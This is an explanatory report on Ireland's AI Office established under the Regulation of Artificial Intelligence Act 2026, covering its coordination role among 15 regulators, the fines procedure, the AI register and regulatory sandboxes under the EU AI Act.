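# Ireland's National AI Office under the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026

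## How Ireland came to set up a national AI office

Oifig IS na hÉireann, the AI Office of Ireland, is a public body that coordinates the many regulators that enforce the European Union's AI Act in Ireland. The "IS" stands for *intleacht shaorga*, Irish for artificial intelligence. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, provided for the Office in the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (the 2026 Act). The Office came into being on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Act's general date of application. Ministers called it the National AI Office while it was still a plan.

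### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to public bodies and companies, including firms outside the EU if they put an AI system on the EU market or someone uses the system's output there. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a parliamentary library briefing for members, lists the main exclusions: systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes, those solely for scientific research, and free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or prohibited.

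The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems that pose greater risks. Most systems, such as spam filters, pose little or no risk and face few requirements. Chatbots and similar systems must make it clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems, which pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, must meet many requirements before they go on the market, including risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in an annex to the AI Act, such as recruitment and the management of workers, education, critical infrastructure and border control. Others are high-risk because they form part of a product that EU safety law already covers. The AI Act bans certain practices outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

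Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies build into their own products. The European Commission enforces these rules through its European AI Office. Although several of the leading model providers have a base in Ireland, the Commission is chiefly responsible for overseeing their models, while Irish authorities oversee AI systems on the market and in use.

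### What member states have to supply

An EU regulation applies in every member state without any national act. The AI Act nevertheless leaves a good deal of its machinery for each state to build. A member state must:

- name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and enforces the rules, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale (deadline 2 August 2025);
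- choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact;
- give its authorities adequate staff, money and technical means;
- identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which may then demand documentation about high-risk systems (deadline 2 November 2024);
- lay down penalties and notify the Commission of them (deadline 2 August 2025);
- provide at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing AI systems (original deadline 2 August 2026).

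The AI Act applies directly in Ireland, so the duties of companies were already part of Irish law, as Lynch and Davis point out. Ireland still needed a statute because it lacked the means to enforce those duties. The official *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) is therefore a little misleading when it describes the Bill's primary purpose as giving "domestic legal effect" to the AI Act. Under the 2026 Act, officers of the market surveillance authorities can order a company to correct a breach, prohibit a product or seize it. Adjudicators decide on fines, companies can appeal, and a fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. The 2026 Act also creates criminal offences.

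Ministers have repeatedly described the statute as a technical measure that adds nothing to what the AI Act requires of companies. That is a fair description of companies' duties under the AI Act, but it doesn't cover timing. The bans on prohibited practices took effect on 2 February 2025, so they bound companies in Ireland for almost eighteen months before Irish regulators acquired the 2026 Act's powers. Ireland also introduced the penalties nearly a year after the EU's deadline.

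### A choice, not an obligation

The AI Act does not require a member state to have a national AI office, as Lynch and Davis state explicitly. Under the duties listed above, a state needs some authorities and a contact point, but it can choose where to place them. Spain gave much of the work to one new agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, which is both a market surveillance authority and the country's single point of contact. Ireland could have left its contact point inside a government department, where it sat for a year.

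Ireland created the Office because it had chosen what the government calls a distributed model. In *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025), the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said that any new regulatory function must match an authority's existing remit and expertise and must go into existing structures. The Central Bank would therefore oversee a bank's AI system, and the medical devices regulator would oversee a medical device that contains AI. The 15 authorities must interpret the same EU law consistently, and the department gave this need for coordination as the reason for a central body.

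The 15 authorities include large regulators with long experience of investigations, two government ministers, and the body that runs the public health service.

| Authority | Ordinary field | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | Financial services | Market surveillance |
| Commission for Communications Regulation | Telecoms and post | Market surveillance and notifying |
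| Commission for Railway Regulation | Rail safety | Market surveillance |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Consumer protection, product safety | Market surveillance |
| Data Protection Commission | Personal data | Market surveillance |
| Health and Safety Authority | Workplace safety | Market surveillance |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medicines and medical devices | Market surveillance and notifying |
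| Marine Survey Office | Ship safety | Market surveillance |
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Enterprise policy | Market surveillance and notifying |
| Minister for Transport | Transport policy | Notifying |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Broadcasting and online media | Market surveillance (later addition) |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Energy and water | Market surveillance (later addition) |
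| Health Service Executive | Public health services | Market surveillance (later addition) |
| National Transport Authority | Public transport | Market surveillance (later addition) |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Employment rights | Market surveillance (later addition) |

### From consultation to General Scheme

The choice goes back to May 2024, when the department (then responsible for enterprise, trade and employment) opened a public consultation on how Ireland should configure its competent authorities (the market surveillance and notifying authorities). On 4 March 2025 the government approved the distributed model. It named eight existing bodies, the first eight in the table, and said that a later decision would add more authorities and a lead regulator to coordinate enforcement. An existing authority could have filled that role, but by September the lead regulator was to be a new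 body.

The government made a second decision on 22 July 2025. The designation regulations (S.I. 366 of 2025) followed a week later, four days before the EU deadline. A statutory instrument, or S.I., is a legal rule made by a minister rather than by parliament. The regulations designated ten of the 15 authorities and made the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment the interim single point of contact, until the 2026 Act gave that role to the Office.

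On 16 September 2025 the department published the full list of 15 and announced that Ireland was among the first six member states to have designated their authorities. In the same statement it promised a National AI Office by 2 August 2026. The five later additions still needed an amendment to the designation regulations, and according to Lynch and Davis, the government's outline of the Bill, published in February 2026, treated that amendment as still under way. The amendment matters because the 2026 Act gives its enforcement powers only to authorities covered by the designation regulations. Without it, the Workplace Relations Commission, for instance, would be on the department's list but have none of those powers.

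The outline, the Government of Ireland's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), came out on 4 February 2026. It proposed an independent statutory body under the department's remit, named Oifig Intleachta Shaorga na hÉireann. The enacted text shortens the name to Oifig IS na hÉireann and gives no English version, but the department calls it the "AI Office of Ireland". The 2026 Act reserves "European AI Office" for the Commission's office, which helps avoid confusion between the two similar names.

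The Minister sent the General Scheme and the outline of a separate bill on data to the parliament's Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, intending to merge the two. The government still listed them as a single bill in its summer legislative programme, but the Bill that reached parliament dealt only with AI.

### Thirty-two days

The government approved publication of the Bill on 17 June 2026, as the department announced in *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Bill appeared on 19 June, with 139 sections in ten parts. The Dáil, the lower house, debated the Bill's general principles at Second Stage on 24 June and completed all remaining stages on 30 June. The Seanad, the upper house, completed its Second Stage on 1 July, according to the Chartered Governance Institute (2026). President Catherine Connolly signed the Bill on 21 July.

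The timetable for 30 June left little room for changes. In the Oireachtas' *Order of Business* (2026), the government proposed giving the Dáil two hours for the detailed examination of the Bill and all later stages. When the time ran out, a single vote would settle whatever remained, including only amendments that the Minister had put down or accepted. An opposition amendment that the Dáil had not reached by then would fall without a vote of its own. Two other bills, on a gas reserve and on passenger numbers at Dublin Airport, had the same two-hour limit that day.

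No amendment passed in either house. The final text was identical to the Bill as published, which the law firm Matheson called unusual in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). Some members wanted the Bill to do more. Rose Conway-Walsh of Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, supported it but asked for independent resourcing and stronger protection for workers, according to a summary of her speech in Videoparlament's *Rose Conway-Walsh* (2026).

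The government argued that the Bill had to pass quickly to meet an EU deadline. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, told the Dáil that Ireland had to have its supervisory and enforcement structures in place by 2 August, as The Anglo-Celt reported in *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). That deadline had been in the AI Act since its publication in July 2024. Parliament was short of time because the Bill arrived six weeks before the deadline, more than four months after the General Scheme.

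The hurry left less time for scrutiny, though some had already taken place. The joint committee held hearings on four days between February and May and invited written submissions from the public. But it was examining an outline of the Bill, and it had not published a report when the Bill reached the Dáil. No regulatory impact analysis of the Bill appeared to be public either. Lynch and Davis, whose briefing is dated the day before the first debate, had planned to compare how other member states organise AI supervision but did not have time to do it in the detail they intended. That comparison would have been especially useful because the AI Act left the structure of supervision to each state and the Office was the largest optional element in the Bill.

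### Commencement and establishment

No part of the 2026 Act could take effect until a minister ordered it. S.I. 403, the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026*, brought nearly all of the Act into operation on 31 July. S.I. 404, the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026*, established the Office on the same date, two days earlier than the government had promised the previous September. The department named Paul Byrne as the Office's first chief executive in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) and expected the Office to be operational by 2 August.

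Section 78 lists the authorities that can use the 2026 Act's main procedure for fines, and S.I. 403 held back only two entries on that list, (a) and (e). The two authorities concerned probably cannot yet seek fines by this route, although their other powers are in operation.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI and the law still to come

While the Bill went through the Oireachtas, the EU was amending the AI Act, the law that the Bill was meant to enforce. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to simplify the Act, on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, four days before the Office was established.

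The Omnibus mainly postpones the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that form part of a regulated product. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and stops the high-risk rules from applying directly to AI-enabled machinery. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

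The postponement weakens the argument for urgency only in hindsight. The new dates were not yet in force when the Dáil passed the Bill on 30 June. If the government had relied on them, it would have risked having the full high-risk rules apply in August with no one able to enforce them. Because of the postponement, the Office and the 15 authorities began with much less work than their planners had expected in 2025, and they have until December 2027 to prepare for the first of the high-risk rules.

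Ireland also has to legislate again, because the text of the 2026 Act was fixed on 19 June, more than five weeks before the Omnibus took effect. In its July announcement, the department promised further legislation in the autumn to cover the Omnibus amendments and some remaining requirements of the AI Act. Matheson expected this to be a second act of parliament. The government appears not to have published such a bill by early December 2026. Matheson also reported plans for a separate statutory instrument to make the Office a market surveillance authority, which the AI Act requires a single point of contact to be.

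## Coordinating Irish regulators and dealing with the EU

The Office has to get 15 authorities to apply one EU law in the same way, and the 2026 Act gives it very little power over any of them. The statute has no definition of coordination, but section 9, which lists the Office's functions, gives a fair idea of what the Oireachtas had in mind. The Office must:

- coordinate the competent authorities "to encourage consistent implementation and supervision" of the AI Act;
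- help them cooperate and share information, and support their joint investigations and enforcement;
- help them get technical, legal and regulatory expertise;
- promote AI innovation and literacy, and make people more aware of their rights and duties under the AI Act;
- advise the Minister on request.

A regulator that hears the Office out and then goes its own way has broken no rule.

### No power of command

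The Office cannot order a regulator to open a case, drop one or interpret the AI Act in a particular way, because no section gives it that power. Section 9(4) does grant it "all such powers as are necessary or expedient" for its functions, and a chief executive might cite those words to justify such an order. That argument would probably fail, because the Office's function is to encourage consistency, which hardly requires a power to overrule a body that parliament has given its own powers.

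The Office also cannot decide which regulator leads when two have a claim to the same case. The 2026 Act leaves that to the regulators. Under section 63, market surveillance authorities may sign cooperation agreements with each other, with the Office, or with bodies such as the police and the tax authority. Every agreement must allow the parties to share information, and must allow one party to hold back while another deals with a matter. But signing is voluntary, and a regulator's action is still valid if it breaches an agreement. If two regulators both insist on leading, or both decline, the Office can only try to persuade them to agree. The Minister could perhaps strengthen the Office's position by an order under section 10, which allows additional functions "connected with" its existing ones.

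The Office also cannot investigate unless it is a market surveillance authority. Only those authorities can appoint authorised officers, who may enter premises, demand records and buy products under a cover identity.

### Forum, expertise and foreign agreements

Section 45 requires the Office to establish a cooperation forum where the competent authorities can exchange information. Its single sentence does not provide for a chair, a meeting schedule or a way of reaching decisions, and does not require regulators to attend. The 15 authorities had already been meeting in a similar body, the National AI Implementation Committee, since 16 September 2025, according to *Ready Set Regulate Ireland's New National AI Office and Competent Authorities* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The forum gives such meetings a statutory basis and makes the Office responsible for holding them.

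Shared expertise may be more useful. Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires each state to ensure that its authorities have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. The Central Bank can build such a team, but the Commission for Railway Regulation might go years without an AI case and would struggle to justify one. The Office can arrange for the Commission to use specialists, including outside consultants. This only partly solves the problem, because Article 70(3) is about the authorities' own staff, and a small regulator still needs someone who can recognise an AI problem and ask the specialist the right question.

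Section 44 allows the Office to make cooperation agreements with foreign bodies that do similar work. Any authority that another member state has designated under the AI Act qualifies automatically, and a body outside the EU can also qualify. The Office does not have to publish these agreements, but may do so if all parties consent. Irish regulators, by contrast, must publish the agreements they make under section 63 and send them to the Minister within a month.

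### The AI register

Section 43 requires the Office to set up an AI register "as soon as practicable". The name suggests a catalogue of the AI systems in use in Ireland, but the register is mainly a record of things that have gone wrong. It must contain:

- all instances of prohibited AI practices in Ireland;
- serious incidents that companies report to regulators;
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
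- any other incidents or notifications that the AI Act requires someone to report.

The national register includes critical infrastructure because the AI Act requires each state to register those systems nationally instead of in the EU database. Most other high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses, such as recruitment tools, are registered in the EU database.

The register depends on information from regulators. Under section 60, they must send the Office a copy of each serious incident notification. For prohibited practices, they only have to send the Office a copy of their annual reports to the Commission, so an entry could be many months late even though section 43 calls for regular updates.

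It is also unclear who will be able to read the register. The 2026 Act requires it to be "secure and accessible" but does not require its publication. Other provisions explicitly require publication on a website, as with the Office's annual report. There is an obvious case for keeping a list of critical infrastructure systems secret. The case for withholding the record of prohibited practices is much weaker, and the Office could publish that part separately.

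### The single point of contact

Section 42 makes the Office Ireland's single point of contact and ends the Minister's interim role. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) described the contact point as the interface with the public, other member states and EU bodies. Anyone who doesn't know which Irish regulator to approach can contact the Office. Despite the name, regulators still report directly to the Commission each year, and they deal with their counterparts abroad themselves when they stop a test of an AI system that is also under way in another country.

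Article 70(2) of the AI Act requires the contact point to be a market surveillance authority, and the 2026 Act does not make the Office one. That Act consistently distinguishes the two, for example by letting a person complain to "a relevant market surveillance authority or the Office". The designation would have to come from a statutory instrument, possibly S.I. 405, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). According to the department's summary, S.I. 405 designates unnamed "further bodies" as market surveillance authorities. They could be the Office, the authorities on the list of 15 that the 2025 regulations had not yet designated, or both. If the Office is not among them, Ireland's contact point does not yet meet the EU requirement.

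Designating the Office would have limited effect. An authority's inspectors can act only on AI products for which it is the designated authority. If the Office were designated but assigned no products, its inspectors would have nothing to inspect. It also still could not seek fines, because it is not among the authorities that section 78 allows to use the main procedure.

Under Article 65 of the AI Act, each member state appoints one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once. The representative must have the power to promote consistency among the state's authorities, which is very close to the Office's own function. Someone from the Office would be Ireland's natural choice, but the 2026 Act leaves the government free to send a civil servant from the department.

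The European AI Office, by contrast, enforces rules itself. It supervises general-purpose models and, under Article 75, AI systems based on them when the same company developed both the system and the model, even if that company runs its European business from Dublin.

In its original proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission went further and asked for exclusive authority over such systems, except those in regulated products, and over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Such a division would take much potential work away from Irish regulators, because so many of the companies concerned have their European headquarters in Ireland. The 2026 Act can probably accommodate the change fairly easily, because both the Office and the regulators may forward a complaint to the European AI Office if it "concerns Article 75".

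### The route to a fine

The Office nominates the independent adjudicators who decide on fines. The Minister sets the criteria for the job and must appoint the Office's nominees unless they do not meet those criteria or lack independence. The Office also keeps the list of adjudicators and may make rules for their proceedings.

A case then runs as follows:

1. An authorised officer of the market surveillance authority serves a notice of suspected non-compliance on the company, which may reply.
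2. With the authority's consent, the officer refers the case to the Office.
3. The Office assigns the next available adjudicator on a numbered list. It cannot pick a favourite.
4. The adjudicator gives the company at least 30 working days to make submissions, decides on the balance of probabilities whether it committed the breach, and sets the fine.
5. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It may refuse if it is not satisfied that a breach took place.
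6. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it doesn't, the authority asks the court to confirm the decision, and only then does the fine take effect.

The High Court must confirm an unchallenged decision unless it contains a fundamental error of law or the fine is manifestly excessive.

Eleven authorities are listed for this procedure, but the commencement order held back two of them, Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission. The Central Bank uses its own sanctions process instead, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) decides on fines itself through a panel of at least three of its members. The remaining market surveillance authority, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, has no way to seek or impose a fine under the 2026 Act.

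These differences could produce different results for the same conduct. Read literally, the CCPC's new power to fine does not cover the AI Act's bans, because the definition of an infringement in that part of the statute begins at Article 16 and the bans are in Article 5. This looks like a drafting slip, since a later section sets the CCPC's maximum fine for breaking the bans. Only parliament can amend the statute to fix this, though the Office can raise the problem.

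### A CV-screening system that rejects women

Suppose that in 2028, after the high-risk rules for recruitment systems have begun to apply, a retailer in Cork buys a system that ranks job applications. The system ranks women below men with the same experience. A rejected applicant suspects this and wants to complain.

A person with an employment complaint doesn't need to know which regulator is responsible, because section 61 lets them complain to the Office. The Office makes an initial assessment, may forward the complaint and must tell the person in writing if it does. It would probably forward the complaint to the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC), which already handles employment rights. The WRC may investigate, pass the complaint to another authority or take no further action. Section 61 sets no deadline for these steps and no limit on how many times authorities can pass a complaint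 on.

If the employer were a bank, the choice of regulator would be less obvious. The *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025) designate the Central Bank under a provision of the AI Act about systems that financial firms use in direct connection with their financial services. Hiring staff is probably not such a use, so the case should still go to the WRC, but the two regulators would have to agree on that.

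Once it takes the case, the WRC can demand the developer's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. It can order the developer to correct the system. If the system presents a risk to fundamental rights, the WRC can prohibit it with immediate effect. To impose a fine, it would follow the six steps above. The maximum for breaching a developer's or an employer's duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a public body would pay at most €1 million. Fines go to the state. An applicant who wants compensation has to bring a discrimination claim under older equality law. The WRC also hears those claims.

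The Data Protection Commission's role as a market surveillance authority covers areas such as policing, migration and the courts, not recruitment. But a CV is personal data, so the Commission could open its own inquiry under data protection law. The retailer could then face two overlapping investigations even if the regulators had a cooperation agreement, because the power to hold back applies only to work under the AI Act.

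The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission can demand the system's documentation, and must tell the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) when it does. If the documents don't settle whether the system discriminates, it can ask the WRC to have the system tested. The 2026 Act seems weaker than the EU AI Act on this point. Article 77(3) of the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority, here the WRC, to organise the test. Section 59 of the 2026 Act has the WRC consider the request and organise a test if the WRC has proposed that one is required. The EU text would prevail in a dispute, but the human rights commission might have to contest a refusal to get its test.

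Whether the case reaches the AI register depends largely on the developer. Under the AI Act, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights is a serious incident, which the developer must report to the regulator. The WRC would then send a copy of the report to the Office, which would add an entry to the register. A developer that denies any discrimination will not file a report, and a complaint from an applicant does not count as one. Some of the most contested cases could therefore be missing from the register, at least until a regulator has established the facts.

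The Office can find the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) a statistician, bring the three bodies together and assign the adjudicator, but it cannot make the WRC take the case.

### One regulator or many

The argument for the distributed model is that regulators who know a sector will understand what AI does in it. When the government chose the model, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) pointed to the "deep knowledge and expertise" of the existing bodies. The CV case supports this argument, because whether a hiring process discriminates is mainly a question about employment, and the WRC has more experience with such questions than a new AI agency could acquire in several years. Existing regulators also have inspectors, lawyers and working relationships with the companies they supervise.

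Critics worry about gaps between the regulators. In July 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted to complain that TikTok's recommender systems harm children in ways that the AI Act prohibits. It could not do so because the state had not named an authority to receive the complaint, as Shrishak (2025) told ministers on its behalf in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*. The ICCL (2025) added that the individual authorities' responsibilities remained unclear. The government signed the designation regulations three weeks later, but they did not clarify this. They assigned authorities to product-safety laws, financial firms and the Data Protection Commission's areas, but none of the designations mentions the bans in Article 5.

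Section 61 partly answers this objection, since the ICCL can now send its complaint to the Office. The harder part of the objection remains, because the Office can forward a complaint that no regulator wants, but the regulator that receives it can decline to act.

Companies have too many regulators to deal with. In *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the law firm RPC advised them to expect coordinated enforcement from several authorities and to work out in advance which ones are likely to regulate them. Large companies can afford this preparation more easily than start-ups can.

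Uneven capacity among regulators is the other weakness, and the 2026 Act makes it worse. The Irish Times (2026) headlined its 10 August editorial "Ireland is spreading the burden widely", and that burden includes enforcement costs. The authority that brings a case pays the adjudicator a daily rate for every working day from assignment to finding. It also bears its own costs and keeps none of the fine. The Central Bank could easily afford this, but a small regulator might well hesitate to bring a case against a company that can prolong the proceedings. The Office helps with expertise but does not cover this expense.

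The government's answer to fears of fragmentation is the Office itself. Lynch and Davis quote a statement in which the Minister, Peter Burke, called it a "strong, independent institution at the centre of our AI regulatory system". The Office is at the centre of that system, but it is hard to call it strong when it cannot settle a dispute between two regulators.

Spain's approach partly resembles Ireland's. The Spanish agency, AESIA, is the main supervisor, but the government's draft law of March 2025 left finance, justice, elections and some biometric uses to existing bodies. AESIA would supervise the rest, including recruitment, so it would handle any case that no other body covers, but it would have to learn about many sectors from scratch. Ireland could have had most of the benefit by making one authority, perhaps the Office, responsible for whatever the others do not cover. The 2026 Act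 has no such rule, and this seems a more serious defect than the number of regulators.

### August to December 2026

There is little evidence yet of how well the Office coordinates. By early December 2026 it appears not to have published an AI register, a cooperation agreement or an account of the forum's work. Four months is a short time for a new body, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has removed most of what the register would record. Until December 2027, companies have hardly any serious incidents to report under the AI Act, and the Office has no high-risk cases like that of the CV-screening system to coordinate.

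The bans are an exception because they already apply. If someone complained about TikTok's recommender systems, the Office would have to assess the complaint now, and either find an Irish regulator willing to act or decide that the matter is for the EU to handle.

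## The regulatory sandbox for testing AI systems

The Office mostly deals with other regulators, but the regulatory sandbox would bring it into direct contact with companies that develop AI. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a sandbox as a "controlled framework" in which a competent authority lets a company develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, following a plan and under the authority's supervision.

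The European Parliament briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea of a sandbox to Britain's 2016 rules on financial technology. British firms had a strong reason to join because many needed a licence before they could serve customers, and the sandbox offered a restricted one. Most AI developers need no licence, so an AI sandbox has to attract them with something else.

### From application to exit report

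Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act outline the procedure and leave the details to an implementing act, a set of binding rules that the European Commission adopts. There are four stages:

1. The company applies, alone or with a partner such as a hospital that would use the system. The selection criteria must be transparent and fair, and the authority has three months to decide.
2. The company and the authority agree a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. If the company wants to test the system in real-world conditions, the plan must cover that test too.
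3. The company develops, trains or tests the system under supervision, and the authority advises it on how to comply with the AI Act. If a significant risk appears that the company cannot reduce, the authority can stop the test.
4. The authority writes an exit report on the work, its results and the lessons learned. The company can also ask for written proof of what it completed successfully.

A sandbox can be digital, physical or a mixture of the two, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

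### What a company gains

A high-risk system with an exit report still needs a conformity assessment, the check before sale that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The company may use the report as evidence, and regulators and assessment bodies must take it "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, if a participating company keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for infringing the Act. If another regulator took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on the law it enforces, the company is also protected from fines under that law. The company must still compensate anyone its experiment harms, and regulators can still order corrections.

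This protection matters mainly for tests on real users and for data protection law, which applies from the first day of development. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to development and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company that trains a system on its own servers therefore has few duties under the Act that it could breach.

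The guidance is probably the main benefit for most participants. A start-up can find out whether its system counts as high-risk and what documentation it will need before it spends money on the wrong design.

### What section 46 provides

Under section 46, the Office "may establish" one or more sandboxes, and the Minister may make regulations for this purpose after consulting the other ministers responsible for the regulators. The regulations can cover selection criteria, conditions of participation, monitoring and guidelines for other regulators. The section contains none of these rules, so a company cannot tell from it who may apply or how.

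Section 46 is worded more weakly than Article 57 of the EU AI Act, which makes a sandbox compulsory. If the Office never opened one, Ireland would breach Article 57 even though the Office would not breach section 46.

The General Scheme, as RPC described it, would instead have obliged the Office to establish a national sandbox, take part in an EU-level one, or both. It left the guidelines and procedures to the Office, as Lynch and Davis note, and did not provide for ministerial regulations. The new arrangement gives parliament more control, because either house can annul the regulations within 21 sitting days. It is also likely to be slower, and the Office cannot change the regulations itself if they work badly.

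It is unclear whether the Office must wait for regulations before it opens a sandbox. Section 46(1) gives it the power without requiring regulations first, so it could probably start without them, but a cautious chief executive might wait.

The Office's legal status is a bigger problem. Under the AI Act, a competent authority has to establish the sandbox, and the Office is one only if a statutory instrument designates it. Section 46 refers to "other relevant competent authorities", so the drafters seem to have assumed that the Office would be one by the time it opened a sandbox. Without that designation, a sandbox run by the Office alone would not meet Ireland's duty, and participants could not be sure they were protected from fines. The Office could avoid the problem by running the sandbox jointly with a designated regulator.

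### Priority for small firms

The General Scheme allowed the Office to give priority to small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, that met the selection criteria. Lynch and Davis point out that section 46 omits this priority, although Article 62(1)(a) of the AI Act requires it.

The requirement still applies despite the omission, because the AI Act prevails over the 2026 Act and the Digital Omnibus on AI left Article 62 unchanged. The Minister could fix the omission by writing the priority into the regulations, but the Office must apply it either way.

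Priority for small firms matters because places will be limited, as each participant needs its own plan and supervision. A start-up with ten employees usually lacks the lawyers who can give a large company much of the guidance the sandbox would provide. Article 58 also requires access to be free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs. Priority does not guarantee a place, however, and the Office can turn away a small firm that does not meet the criteria.

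Some companies will have to apply to an EU-level sandbox instead. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows the European AI Office to open a sandbox for the systems it supervises. These include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A very large platform based in Dublin would therefore apply to the European AI Office, while an Irish start-up that builds a product on another company's model would normally apply to the Irish office. SMEs have priority in the EU-level sandbox too. So do "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category, but Article 62 does not give them the same priority in Ireland.

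### Using patient records

Suppose a hospital in Galway and a start-up want to build a triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. They want to train it on ten years of patient records. The hospital collected those records to treat people, and data protection law restricts their use for other purposes.

Section 47 of the 2026 Act and Article 59 of the AI Act allow sandbox participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if they are developing a system to protect a substantial public interest in an area such as health, public safety or transport. A triage tool should qualify. The CV-screening system discussed earlier probably would not, because private recruitment is not one of the listed areas.

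The hospital and the start-up would have to meet further conditions. They must:

- show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough to meet the requirements for high-risk systems;
- keep the records in a separate, protected environment, and share them further only as EU data protection law allows;
- not share any personal data created in the sandbox outside it;
- make sure that the processing does not lead to decisions about the people in the records;
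- delete the records when their participation ends or the retention period expires.

They could therefore run the tool on last year's admissions and compare its rankings with the nurses' decisions. Article 59 would not let them use it to decide which current patients a doctor sees first. They would need a real-world test, with its own safeguards, to do that.

The Office must involve the Data Protection Commission in any sandbox that processes personal data. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked for the role of data protection authorities to be made explicit while the Omnibus was under negotiation. The adopted text requires the competent data protection authorities to take part in the supervision. The Data Protection Commission's involvement also helps the hospital, because the protection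 from fines extends to data protection law if the Data Protection Commission has supervised the project and given guidance.

A triage tool may also be a medical device, which would make it a matter for the Health Products Regulatory Authority as well. Article 57(10) requires that any other authority whose remit covers the system be involved. Section 47 names only the Data Protection Commission, and section 46 leaves cooperation with other regulators to the Minister's regulations, "where appropriate". The regulations should make this cooperation compulsory.

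### Real-world testing outside the sandbox

A company that only wants to test a high-risk system on real users can apply under section 48 to the market surveillance authority for its field, without going through the sandbox or the Office.

| | Sandbox | Real-world testing outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Office | The market surveillance authority |
| Which systems | Innovative AI systems | High-risk AI systems |
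| Time limit | Set in the sandbox plan | Six months, renewable once |
| Exit report | Yes | No |
| Protection from AI Act fines | Yes, on conditions | No |
| Review of a refusal | No procedure in section 46 | Independent reviewer |

The authority must refuse permission unless the company meets every condition in Article 60(4). These include a testing plan and safeguards for people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. Under the AI Act, 30 days of silence counts as approval only in states whose law allows tacit approval. Section 48 does not mention tacit approval and sets no deadline for a decision, so a company in Ireland probably has to wait for an answer.

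After a refusal, the company has 14 working days to ask for a review under section 50. The authority appoints an independent reviewer, who can recommend that it reconsider. The authority then makes the final decision and can refuse again.

Section 49 lets an authority stop or change a test that is under way. The authority must first notify the company, and if the company does not respond, the decision takes effect 14 working days after the notice. The section has no faster procedure for emergencies. The AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring the company to act immediately after a serious incident, and to suspend the test if it cannot reduce the risk.

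The EU's Omnibus also extended real-world testing. Article 60 originally covered only uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and now also covers regulated products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests for cars, aircraft, trains and machinery. A state that allows them must adopt its own framework and notify the European Commission. The 2026 Act, which predates the change, has no such framework.

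### The August 2027 deadline

Ireland's sandbox must be operational by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, as adopted, postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the AI Act, shows the same change. Lynch and Davis, writing before the Omnibus became law, give 2 August 2026 in their text and 2 December 2027 in their timeline.

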